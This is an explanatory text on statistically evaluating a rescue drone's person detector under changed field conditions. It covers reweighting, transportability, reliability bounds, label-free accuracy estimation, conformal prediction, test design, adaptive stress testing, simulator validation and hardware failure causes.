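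The word "fog" in a flight log can mislead the service in the same way. Suppose the testers wrote it only when they couldn't see across the valley, while the crews write it for any mist. The testers' 60 per cent then doesn't apply to what the crews call fog, and the estimate of 76.5 per cent is probably too low. If the crews use the word as the testers did, the valley really is that foggy and the estimate may be right. The service can't tell which from the logs alone, so it has to ask the crews what they mean.

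Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a *selection diagram*. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and an extra node points to every variable whose workings may differ between the two places. The detector's diagram would have arrows from weather to visibility and from visibility to whether the detector marks a person. An extra node pointing to the weather means that the valley may have more fog. Reweighting can account for this if the testers recorded visibility. An extra node pointing directly to the detector's output, perhaps because the crews' cameras have scratched lenses, means that the rates within each condition may have changed too. If a variable has no extra node, the evaluator is claiming that it works the same way in both places.

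A result is then *transportable* if the available data determine a single answer in every causal model that fits the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim give rules for deciding this before anyone has collected data. The rules can't be used to check the diagram, which has to come from people who know the system and the field. Simple reweighting requires the same knowledge, but the requirement is hidden. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

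Data that don't determine a single answer may still narrow the range of possible answers. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) search the causal models that fit both the diagram and the existing data for the one in which a classifier does worst. The classifier's error in that model is an upper bound on its error in the new setting. The range for smoke is a crude version of the same idea, using a diagram that contains no information about smoke.

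They also built an artificial example that shows why good results in two places may not be reassuring. One classifier had error rates of 1 and 4 per cent in two known settings and 49 per cent in a third, because it relied on a feature that was nearly noise-free in the first two and useless in the third. A second classifier, which used only the direct causes of the outcome, was wrong 20 per cent of the time in every setting. Anyone choosing between them on results from the two known settings would have picked the first. Relying on causes alone isn't always best, though. A third classifier used a consequence of the outcome, produced by a mechanism that stayed the same across settings, and its error never exceeded 5 per cent.

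### Bounds for a system that has never failed in testing

The detector missed 90 people in the trials, so the service has a miss rate to reweight. Some functions ought to fail so rarely that testers see no failures at all. The usual example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down when readings leave safe limits. If the system passes $N$ independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability of failure is about $3/N$. For the Sizewell B power station in Britain, testers simulated 5,000 emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000.

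That bound holds only if the tests reproduce the operational profile, meaning that the probability of generating a test case equals the probability of meeting that case in operation (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works out what an evaluator can still claim when these probabilities differ.

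Let $p_i$ be the share of condition $i$ in the field, $n_i$ the number of tests in it and $q_i$ its unknown probability of failure. The probability of passing every test is at most $\exp(-\sum_i q_i n_i)$. For confidence $1-\alpha$, the evaluator rules out any set of failure probabilities that would make a clean record less likely than $\alpha$. What remains satisfies

$$\sum_i q_i n_i \leq \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

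The overall probability of failure in the field is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. It is highest when all the failures that this limit allows fall in the condition with the fewest tests for its share of the field, so the bound is

$$\tilde q = \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the drone must fly home when its battery runs low, and that it did so in all 1,000 trials. On the testers' mix of weather, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 per cent. Fog makes up 40 per cent of conditions in the valley, but only 50 of the trials were in fog, so the valley's bound is $(0.40/50) \times 3.0$, or 2.4 per cent. This is eight times as high because fog is eight times as common in the valley as in the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this as a reduction to $1{,}000/8 = 125$ relevant tests. The service can count all 50 trials in fog but only 75 of the others, to match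 the valley's 40 per cent fog.

If 20 per cent of field use is in smoke and the drone was never tested in smoke, then by the same reasoning we have to allow for it failing every time there is smoke. This raises the upper bound on its failure rate to about 22 per cent.

Conditions that were rare in testing can greatly weaken such a claim. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, one class of emergency received 6 of 3,000 tests. When its share of real emergencies rose from 0.2 to 10.2 per cent, the bound rose from 1 failure in 1,000 to about 51 in 1,000. An exact calculation gave 40 in 1,000, so the simple formula is moderately pessimistic. Another 300 tests of that class would have lowered the figure to about 2 in 1,000.

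The effective sample size is not a safe substitute here. An older formula, due to Ehrenberger, in effect divides $\ln(1/\alpha)$ by the effective sample size. In the same example, it gives a bound of about 6 failures in 1,000, when the true bound is 40 in 1,000. (The paper prints 2, apparently because it left out the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$.) An effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so it offers little protection when every failure might occur in one neglected condition.

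### Predicting a new model's accuracy from other models

Every calculation so far has used trials with known right answers. Crews may also bring back thousands of field images in which nobody has marked the people. Labelling these images is slow, and machine-learning researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy with few or no labels.

One approach relies on a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Researchers measure many models' accuracy on ordinary test images and on images from a new setting. When they plot one against the other, the points often fall close to a straight line. They usually apply a probit transform first, which spreads out accuracies near 0 and 100 per cent. To predict another model's accuracy in the new setting, they measure it on the ordinary images and read the prediction off the line. Drawing the line requires labelled images from the new setting,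 so the method saves work only on models tested afterwards.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports the pattern in everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. It held across different kinds of model and amounts of training, but was weaker in some cases, including tissue slides from different hospitals.

An average over all the new images can hide the opposite pattern. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. But in a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60, so models that scored higher on the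 original test tended to do worse on most of the new images.

They used an algorithm to look for such a subset, then confirmed the reversal on models that had played no part in the search, which counts against cherry-picking. Subsets chosen at random kept the positive correlation, and simply picking the hardest images didn't produce the reversal either. The likely cause is shortcuts, which are features that help on the original images and hurt elsewhere. A detector that had learned to look for the volunteers' orange jackets would rank higher on the test but do badly on walkers in grey.

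Researchers still disagree about how common this is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line looks dependable because most benchmarks leave out the kinds of change that would expose a shortcut. However, *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters distracting features of images in graded steps, found that test accuracy still correlated with accuracy on the altered images. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a perfect one, when the new images were copies of the old ones with corruptions such as added noise or altered brightness. On other new data, models with similar test accuracy could perform very differently. A line fitted to artificially faded images may therefore be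 a poor guide to accuracy in real fog.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

*Agreement on the line* does not require labels from the field. The evaluator runs several models on both sets of images and records how often each pair of models gives the same answer. In 2022 Baek and colleagues reported that where accuracy falls on a line, agreement between neural networks does too, and that the two lines nearly coincide. The evaluator can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy.

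Suppose pairs of detectors that agree on 90 per cent of the test images agree on 80 per cent of the field images, and pairs that agree on 80 per cent of the test images agree on 60 per cent in the field. Each point of agreement lost in testing corresponds to two lost in the field. Applying the same relationship to accuracy, a detector with 91 per cent accuracy in testing would have a predicted field accuracy of 82 per cent. (This leaves out the probit transform for simplicity.) The prediction goes wrong if the detectors share a blind spot, because five detectors that all overlook people under trees will agree with one another on those images even though they are all wrong.

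*Average thresholded confidence*, which Garg and colleagues introduced in the same year, needs only one model. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. The evaluator sets a threshold so that the share of test images scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. If the model is right on 910 of 1,000 test images, the threshold is the score that 910 of them exceed. If 1,500 of 2,000 unlabelled field images exceed it, the predicted field accuracy is 75 per cent. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, these predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, but they also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift without further assumptions.

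Estimating accuracy from a program's confidence can fail when that confidence is misplaced. The Air Force targeting program described earlier assigned high confidence to answers that were mostly wrong, so this method would probably have rated it as accurate.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 data sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each data set, it scored how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the correct order. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means a ranking no better than chance, and a negative score means a partly reversed ranking.

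| New images | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.964 | 0.859 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 0.669 | 0.508 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| Chest X-rays of a poorly served patient group | 0.052 | −0.530 |

The satellite results are encouraging for anyone who works with aerial images. The wildlife camera images, with animals half hidden in poor light, are perhaps closer to those from a mountain search. On these, none of the ten methods reached the 0.7 that Yu and colleagues counted as effective. The methods did worst where models had learned a misleading association. In one set of portraits, most blond people were women, and models confidently labelled blond men as not blond.

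These scores also make the methods look better than they are in one respect, because a method could rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one by 20 points. Such a method would help a buyer choosing between detectors, but not a service that has to know whether a detector reaches 80 per cent.

These methods estimate the share of *images* that a model classifies correctly, but the rescue service's claim concerns the share of visible *people* that the detector marks. Suppose the service cuts its field images into 10,000 patches, of which 20 contain a person. A detector that marks nothing would be right on 99.8 per cent of the patches but find nobody. Even a good estimate of overall accuracy would barely reflect this failure, so somebody has to check a sample of the field images for people the detector missed.

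### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns each of a model's answers into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, rather than estimating how often the model is right. For an image patch, the set might be "person", "no person" or both, which means "can't tell".

The evaluator gives each labelled test patch a score for how badly the model's output fits the correct answer, for example one minus the model's confidence in that answer. The evaluator then finds the threshold that 90 per cent of these scores don't exceed, with a small allowance for the new patch. The set for each new patch includes every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. This works if the new patches come from the same distribution as the old ones.

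Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift in 2019. Each test patch $x_i$ receives a weight $w(x_i) = P_{\text{field}}(x_i)/P_{\text{test}}(x_i)$, so that patches typical of the field count for more. When a new patch $x$ arrives, test patch $i$ has the share

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total, and the evaluator chooses the threshold from these shares. The new patch's own share counts as exceeding any threshold, which is what makes the method cautious about unusual inputs.

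In a sample of 1,000 labelled patches with the same mix of weather as the trials, each foggy patch has a weight of 8, because fog is eight times as common in the valley as in the trials, and each clear-day patch has a weight of 0.375. If the model scored badly on 15 foggy patches, they make up 1.5 per cent of the sample but about 12 per cent of the total weight. A threshold that must cover 90 per cent of the weight then has to rise to include some of them, so more new patches will come back as "can't tell".

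If the weights are right, the sets contain the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time on average across field conditions, but coverage can still be poor in one of them. In the valley, coverage of 98 per cent on clear days and at dusk but only 78 per cent in fog would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds under concept shift, for example once rescuers are on the hillside.

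In practice nobody knows the weights, so evaluators usually estimate them by training another model to tell test images from field images. If no test patch contains smoke, the correct weight for a smoky patch is infinite, and its set should contain every possible answer. Evaluators often cap large weights to keep the calculation stable, but the resulting sets are smaller and look more useful while no longer having the guarantee.

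## Designing the missing tests

Reweighting can't supply the missing rate for smoke, so the rescue service has to run new trials. Each one needs a volunteer on a hillside, a crew, a drone and the right weather. Suppose the service can run about 100 before the autumn. Its record lacks 14 pairs of conditions, so the service has to decide which pairs to test first and how many trials to run for each.

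### Ranking the gaps

A simple ranking multiplies how often a condition occurs by how many people a failure would affect. The service might estimate:

| Gap | Searches a year | People missing per search | People at stake a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Fog at dusk | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Smoke, link lost | 0.2 | 40 | 8 |

Fog at dusk is 50 times as common as smoke with a lost link, but the two rank almost equally once the service accounts for the number of people involved. If wildfires became twice as common, smoke with a lost link would rank higher. The service should therefore check whether a plausible change in its estimates would change the ranking.

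The ranking also gives forty deaths in one night the same weight as forty deaths over several years. A service that disagrees can rank disasters separately. Some gaps matter less than their scores indicate. Trials in thick smoke are wasted if crews would never launch in it, whatever the tests showed. A miss also does less harm on a slope that ground teams will walk anyway.

### Choosing the combinations

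Testers often start from a familiar baseline and change one condition at a time. Suppose the drone's detector marks 90 per cent of people on a clear day, 80 per cent on a clear night and 75 per cent in daytime smoke. Darkness lowers the rate by 10 points and smoke by 15, so adding the two losses predicts 65 per cent in smoke at night. The true rate could be 20 per cent, because the drone lights the ground with a lamp at night and smoke reflects the lamplight into the lens. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on another. Tests that change only one condition from the baseline can't reveal it, because the drone never flies in darkness and smoke together.

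Changing one of the service's three factors (light, air and link) at a time from a clear day with a working link takes six combinations. These cover 13 of the 21 pairs of conditions and miss every pair in which both conditions differ from the baseline, such as night and smoke. The full set leaves nothing out but has 18 combinations, three times as many. A *pairwise* set covers every pair at least once, and here nine combinations are enough. Each cell below gives the state of the radio link.

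| | Clear | Fog | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | working (flown) | working (flown) | lost |
| Dusk | working (flown) | lost | working |
| Night | lost | working | lost |

Every row and every column contains both a working and a lost link, so the table covers all 21 pairs. At least nine flights are needed, because there are nine pairs of light and air and each flight can include only one. The service has already flown three of the nine combinations, so flying the other six will close all 14 gaps. It has also arranged the table so that night, smoke and a lost link occur together, because its crews fear that combination most.

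A pairwise set is good for finding failures but poor for identifying their causes. If the detector fails at night in smoke with the link lost, the cause may be any pair of those conditions or all three together. A statistical model with an effect for every condition and every pair would have 14 unknowns, too many to estimate from nine combinations. To narrow down the cause, the service would have to fly again with one condition changed, for example with the link restored.

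Military testers use the same branch of statistics, the design of experiments, on a larger scale. A Pentagon briefing, *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016), describes how planners used it to cover the F-35 fighter's operating conditions in missions from ground attack to combat search and rescue. The method also gave them a defensible way to compare how well the F-35A and the older A-10 support ground troops.

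### How many trials each combination needs

Suppose the service wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detector marks at least 80 per cent of visible people in one combination. If the true rate were exactly 80 per cent, the chance of marking all of $n$ independent people would be $0.8^n$. The service needs enough trials to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

$$0.8^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.8} = 13.4.$$

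So it needs 14 trials without a miss. If it allows one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

$$0.8^n + n(0.2)(0.8^{n-1}) \leq 0.05,$$

which first holds at $n = 22$. Higher rates are much more expensive to show.

| Rate to show | Misses allowed | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 14 |
| 80% | 1 | 22 |
| 95% | 0 | 59 |
| 99% | 0 | 299 |

Running 14 trials in each of the six new combinations takes 84 trials, which fits the budget. Testing all 15 unflown combinations in the full set would take 210.

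The 14-trial plan, however, would often fail good detectors. A detector with a true detection rate of 90 per cent would complete 14 trials without a miss only 23 per cent of the time. It would pass 34 per cent of the time with 22 trials and one miss allowed, and 88 per cent of the time with 100 trials and 13 misses allowed. If the service required 14 trials without a miss in each of the six new combinations, that detector would have about one chance in 7,000 of passing. Failing a 14-trial test is therefore weak evidence that a detector is bad.

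The service also has to set the number of trials and the number of misses allowed before the first flight. Suppose it plans 14 trials, sees one miss, and extends the test to 22 because a 22-trial plan allows one miss. A detector with a true detection rate of 80 per cent now passes 7 per cent of the time, so the result no longer has 95 per cent confidence. Running several tests creates a similar problem. A detector with a true rate of exactly 80 per cent in all six tests would have nearly one chance in four of passing at least one by luck.

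All these figures depend on the trials being independent, but fourteen volunteers tested on one foggy night share the same fog, crew and camera. If results from the same night have a correlation of 0.3, the 14 trials give about as much information as $14/(1 + 13 \times 0.3)$, or roughly three, independent trials. Testing two volunteers on each of seven nights would be better, even though it would use more petrol and mean more lost sleep.

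A pass-or-fail test in fog would be a poor use of trials. The detector marked only 60 per cent of people in daytime fog, so its chance of passing with 14 marks in a row is less than one in a thousand. The service would learn more by measuring how thin the fog must be for the detector to mark 80 per cent of people.

### Searching for the boundary

An adaptive search uses each result to choose the visibility for the next trial. If an evaluator flew at evenly spaced visibilities instead, many of the trials would confirm what is already known.

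One common method fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown curve or surface. It estimates the value at every untested point, with a margin of uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested points. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) describes how a search uses this model to sort conditions into above a threshold, below it or still undetermined, and adds a rule for when to stop. A typical search next tests the point that the model is most likely to misclassify. If the detector does well at a visibility of 2,000 metres and badly at 300, the next flight might be at 900.

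How an evaluator treats the margin matters as much as the estimate. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) counts a disturbance as tolerable only if the system still performs well enough at the pessimistic end of the margin. The method also requires a continuous response, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out. Detection probably declines smoothly as fog thickens, but if the drone's processor shut down at a certain temperature, a smooth curve fitted through the results would show a gradual decline instead of a sudden failure.

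Some failures come from a sequence of events, such as a gust, then glare, then a late turn. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for these in a simulator. At each step an algorithm chooses disturbances to the environment, and it earns a reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. Over many runs it learns to find the most probable route to failure, without access to the system's internal workings. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions, to find the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, so the service could use it to compare the compressed detector on its drones with the uncompressed version.

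*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find failures that no system could avoid and to rediscover the same kinds of failure. For a rescue drone, the search might keep returning cases in which the person lies entirely under a boulder. Corso and colleagues found a more varied and useful set of failures by building domain knowledge into the reward.

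### Why searched runs cannot be averaged

A search favors conditions where the system is likely to fail, so the share of its runs that end in failure is not the system's failure rate. For example, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, intended for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated the images, and the search varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. In each round, the search chose one point where the Gaussian process was uncertain, one on the predicted boundary of failure, and one inside a region where the process predicted likely failures.

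The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs (57.2 per cent), but most of those failures occurred in conditions that an aircraft would seldom meet. Moss and colleagues estimated the probability of failure on a normal approach at 0.58 per cent, about a hundredth of the raw figure. Random sampling of normal approaches would have produced only about six failures in 999 runs, too few to map where the network fails.

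*Importance sampling* is the usual correction. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the system fails at point $x$ and 0 if it does not, $p(x)$ the probability of meeting that point in the field, and $q(x)$ the probability that the search chose it. Then

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

The reweighting that the service applied to its old results can also correct for how the search chose its points. A point chosen a hundred times too often counts for a hundredth as much. But this requires the search to pick points at random with known probabilities, and a search that always takes the single most informative point has no such probabilities. For the runway network, Moss and colleagues therefore used the fitted surface to predict failure or success across a fine grid, and weighted each grid point by how likely an aircraft was to be there.

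So the 0.58 per cent is partly a prediction about points that nobody tested. It also depends on an assumed distribution of approach angles, centred on 3 degrees. Moss and colleagues emphasise that a different assumption could change the result considerably, and they suggest learning the distribution from flight records.

The choice of search method also affects how accurately testers can estimate the probability of failure. On an artificial problem with two separate regions of failure, a search that only refined the boundary misestimated that probability by 94 per cent, while one that also explored and sampled likely failures was off by less than 4 per cent. A search that only refines the boundary can trace one region carefully and miss the other.

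Researchers are still improving the weighted estimates. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts them to systems that make long sequences of decisions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples.

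The trial numbers in the table above don't apply to a search either, because the 95 per cent confidence calculation is valid only for trials drawn at random from the condition. A detector that passes at 14 points an algorithm chose because they looked difficult has given an encouraging result, but not 95 per cent confidence.

### Making a simulator earn trust

Nobody could fly 999 searches on a real hillside, so extensive searches for failures usually take place in simulation, but detailed simulators can be slow. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes a method that finds failures in a crude simulator first and then adapts them to a detailed one. This takes far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than running the whole search there.

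Evaluators can also generate synthetic test images. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends *automatic domain randomisation*, in which software varies the lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise to produce many more scenarios than testers could write by hand. Someone who knows the field conditions still has to set a realistic range for each variable. If the program draws smoke too thin, every smoke image will have that fault, and generating more of them will reduce only the sampling error.

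The best reason to trust a simulator is that it has predicted live results its developers did not use to build or adjust it. The service could divide its live flights into two groups and let the developers tune the simulator on the first. They would then freeze it and record its predictions for the second group before seeing those results. If they adjust it after a bad prediction, they need new flights to test it again, because they have now used the second group for tuning.

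A few successful predictions are weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. Suppose the simulator predicts a rate of 85 per cent in light mist and the detector marks 17 of 20 people, exactly as predicted. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 62 to 97 per cent, so a much worse simulator could have looked just as good. Comparing individual trials is a stricter test. The service can reproduce each flight in the simulator, with the same light, visibility and position of the volunteer, and check whether the simulator predicts which people the detector missed. The guidebook also calls for comparing the spread of live and simulated results as well as their averages.

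A simulation that is accurate in one condition, such as daytime mist, may be inaccurate in another, such as smoke under a lamp. The few live trials should therefore include the points where the simulated results matter most, such as those near the boundary. Moss and colleagues propose a similar approach for the runway network. They would run the search in simulation, choose a representative subset of points that are safe to fly, and compare the network's outputs in flight with those from the simulator. Their published results come from the simulator alone, although the team was already using the work to supplement the aircraft's certification with the US aviation regulator.

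In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that common faults in the test plans it reviewed included weak checks of simulators and limited coverage of environments and threats. It also found differences between the software under test and the software in the field.

### Mixing live and simulated elements

A single test can combine real and simulated parts. The armed forces call this *live, virtual and constructive* testing. Live elements are real people using real equipment. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, and in a constructive one the people are simulated too. The service could fly a real drone with a real crew on a clear night while software added smoke to the video before it reached the detector. A constructive simulation could add three other search teams competing for the crew's attention. The flight, the radio and the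 crew would be real, so only the smoke and the other teams would need separate checking.

The guidebook notes that speeding up such a simulation to save time may make it less realistic, because some autonomous systems' software runs properly only at normal speed. It treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, considers it an open question to what extent better simulation reduces the amount of live testing required.

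The main US test agencies now use these methods. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), auditors visited Air Force, Army and Navy test organisations to see their simulations and their live, virtual and constructive environments in practice. But they found that department policy mostly did not require iterative testing or *digital twins*, virtual copies of a particular system, on the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending.

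### How far developmental results fall in operational tests

The service's old trials used the manufacturer's engineers, and its new ones will use volunteer crews. Past weapons programmes give some idea of how that change may affect results. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) concludes that reliability estimates from operational tests tend to be considerably lower than those from late developmental tests. It cites 52 evaluations that DOT&E sent to Congress for 2006 to 2011. Half of the systems missed their reliability threshold and 30 per cent were judged unsuitable for use, though none was cancelled.

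Part of the gap comes from known faults. According to *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014), 44 programmes had significant problems in initial operational tests in 2013, and a dozen of these had new problems that testers should have found earlier. DOT&E has also complained that some operational tests turned up problems that earlier tests had revealed but nobody had fixed. The Defense Science Board investigated why so many programmes failed and chiefly blamed the abandonment of planned cycles of testing and repair during development.

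These programmes were mostly conventional weapons, so the service can't use the figures to predict how much its detector will decline, but they make it unwise to assume that the results engineers get will hold for volunteers. Operational tests are also short, and the National Research Council warns that they are poorly suited to finding problems of ageing and fatigue. A fortnight of flights with new drones would not show how two winters affect the batteries.

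### Pooling scarce results

Discarding the engineers' trials would waste most of the evidence, but counting them in full would ignore how they differ from the volunteers' trials. Suppose the detector marked people in 30 of the engineers' 50 trials, but in only four of ten trials flown by volunteer crews in daytime fog, perhaps because the volunteers fly higher. Pooling all the trials gives 34 out of 60, or 57 per cent, while the volunteers' trials alone give 40 per cent. If the service counts each of the engineers' trials as a fifth of a volunteer trial, it has 10 marks from 20 trials, or 50 per cent. The result depends heavily on the weight of one fifth, which so far is only a judgement.

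A *Bayesian hierarchical model* estimates the discount from the data. Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values, and update it with results. *Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2024) reviews these methods for pass-or-fail tests of complex systems, which may be too expensive to test enough times. A hierarchical model also links related groups, so results from one group inform estimates for the others.

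*Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, by Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, applies this to the Stryker, a family of US Army armoured vehicles on a common chassis. The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between mission-ending failures. Analysts normally used only the operational test, dividing the miles driven by the number of failures. For the commander's vehicle this gave 8,494 miles, based on a single failure, although none of the six vehicles had travelled more than 2,000 miles. The estimate from developmental testing had been below 2,200 miles.

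In the hierarchical model, each variant $i$ had its own failure rate, $\lambda_i$ in developmental tests and $\lambda_i/\eta$ in operational tests, with the same $\eta$ between 0 and 1 for all variants. With $\eta = 0.5$, every variant would travel half as far between failures in operational use. The model produced a more realistic figure for the commander's vehicle and narrower intervals for variants with few failures. The medical evacuation vehicle had no failures in the operational test, so the usual method could give only a lower limit for it, but the hierarchical model gave an estimate.

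The extra precision comes from assumptions. The model assumes that the variants are similar enough for data on one to improve estimates for the others, and that operational conditions affect them all in the same proportion. Because $\eta$ cannot exceed 1, the model cannot show that the vehicles did better in operational tests, whatever the data. It also assumes a constant failure rate, so it leaves out wear. In a second, invented example, Fronczyk and colleagues found steady improvement in four vehicles over three phases of testing, where separate analyses showed it in only two. But their model required improvement between phases, and they acknowledge that analysts should check how much such assumptions affect the result.

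If the service used a shared discount, it would be assuming that volunteers lower the detection rate by the same proportion in clear air, at dusk and in fog. That may be false if the volunteers fly well by day and badly in the dark. The National Academies point out that any test that loads a Stryker onto a transport aircraft is good evidence that the vehicle can be transported, whoever ran it, but that measures of effectiveness and survivability are harder to combine because they usually depend on the situation. The service can probably pool its records of motor failures from every flight, but it should be much more cautious about pooling detection rates.

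A hierarchical model would produce a detection rate for smoke even before anyone had flown in it, by treating smoke as a relative of fog. The National Research Council envisages estimates for untested environments that lie between tested ones. Mist at 900 metres' visibility fits that description, because the service has flown at 300 and 2,000 metres. But wildfire smoke at night is outside the range of conditions the service has flown in, so the estimate would come almost entirely from the assumed resemblance to fog.

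## Testing heat, weather and sensor limits

When the rescue service flies in smoke at night and the detector misses a volunteer, the cause may be the hardware rather than the model. The battery may have run down before the drone reached the slope, dust may have covered the lens, or the processor may have been too hot to keep up with the camera. The service has to find the cause, because cleaning a lens takes a minute and retraining a model may take months.

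### From the weather to the output

Fog, smoke and dust scatter light on its way from the person to the camera. If the fog is even, the contrast that remains after a distance $d$ is roughly

$$C = C_0\,e^{-3d/V},$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast in clear air and $V$ is the visibility, here the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent. With 300 metres' visibility, a camera 60 metres above a person keeps 55 per cent of the contrast. At 120 metres it keeps 30 per cent. If volunteer crews fly twice as high as the engineers did, the model has a much fainter figure to work with in the same fog. A flight log that says only "fog" leaves out both of the numbers that determine the contrast. The formula also assumes daylight, so it doesn't cover smoke at night, when the drone's own lamp lights up the smoke.

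Movement smears the image while the shutter is open. The length of the smear in pixels is

$$b = \frac{v\,t}{g},$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the camera's view moves over the ground, $t$ is the exposure time and $g$ is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres a second and each pixel covers 3 centimetres. At noon, with an exposure of a thousandth of a second, the smear is a third of a pixel. At dusk the camera may need a fiftieth of a second, and the smear grows to about 7 pixels, when a person lying down is only about 17 pixels wide. A gust that rocks the camera by 10 degrees a second at a height of 60 metres moves the view by roughly another 10 metres a second, which can double the smear. Wind that does no harm at noon can therefore ruin the images at dusk.

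Heat affects the processor and the battery. Most processors slow down, or *throttle*, as they approach their temperature limit. The model still gives the same answer for each image it processes, but it processes fewer images per second. Suppose a person is visible to a drone for one second through a gap in the trees, and the model has an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting them in each image. At ten images a second, it detects the person 97 per cent of the time, but at two images a second, only 51 per cent. Successive images look alike, so the real loss would probably be smaller, but per-image accuracy wouldn't reflect it.

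Throttling also takes time to set in, so a drone may do well in a five-minute demonstration on a hot day but do poorly in a forty-minute search. Testers should keep flying until the processor's temperature stops rising. Lithium-ion batteries deliver less energy in the cold. Many chargers cut out when the cells are too hot, so a drone that lands hot may have to wait before it can fly again.

A replacement camera can change the model's input even in clear weather. Its lens, noise, colours and automatic sharpening may differ from those of the camera that took the training images, even if the pictures look the same to the crew. The service can check this by mounting both cameras on one drone, so that they film the same people. Suppose that out of 100 people the model marks 78 from both cameras, 12 only from the old one, 3 only from the new one and 7 from neither. The share of people it marks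 is then 90 per cent with the old camera and 81 per cent with the new one. If the cameras were equally good, the 15 people marked from only one camera would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3 only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The same two rates would be weaker evidence if each camera had filmed a different group of 100 people, because chance alone would then produce a gap at least that wide about 7 per cent of the time.

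### Finding which link failed

To tell these causes apart, the service has to take a measurement at each link between the hillside and the model's answer.

| Link | What to record | Sign that this link failed |
|---|---|---|
| Air and light | Visibility, light level, distance to the person | Nobody can find the person in the image |
| Lens and camera | Exposure time; a photograph of a test chart before and after each flight | The second photograph of the chart is worse |
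| Power | Charge, battery temperature, time in the air | The drone turned back before it had covered the slope |
| Processor | Temperature, speed, number of images received and processed | Images reached the processor but the model never ran on them |
| Model | Its output for every image | The person is clear in a processed image, without a mark |

Suppose 100 volunteers spread out over a slope on a hot, windy afternoon. The drone reaches 80 of them before its battery runs low. It takes a usable image of 72, the processor handles the images of 60, and the model marks 54. The overall rate is the product of the rates at each link:

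$$\frac{80}{100} \times \frac{72}{80} \times \frac{60}{72} \times \frac{54}{60} = 0.54.$$

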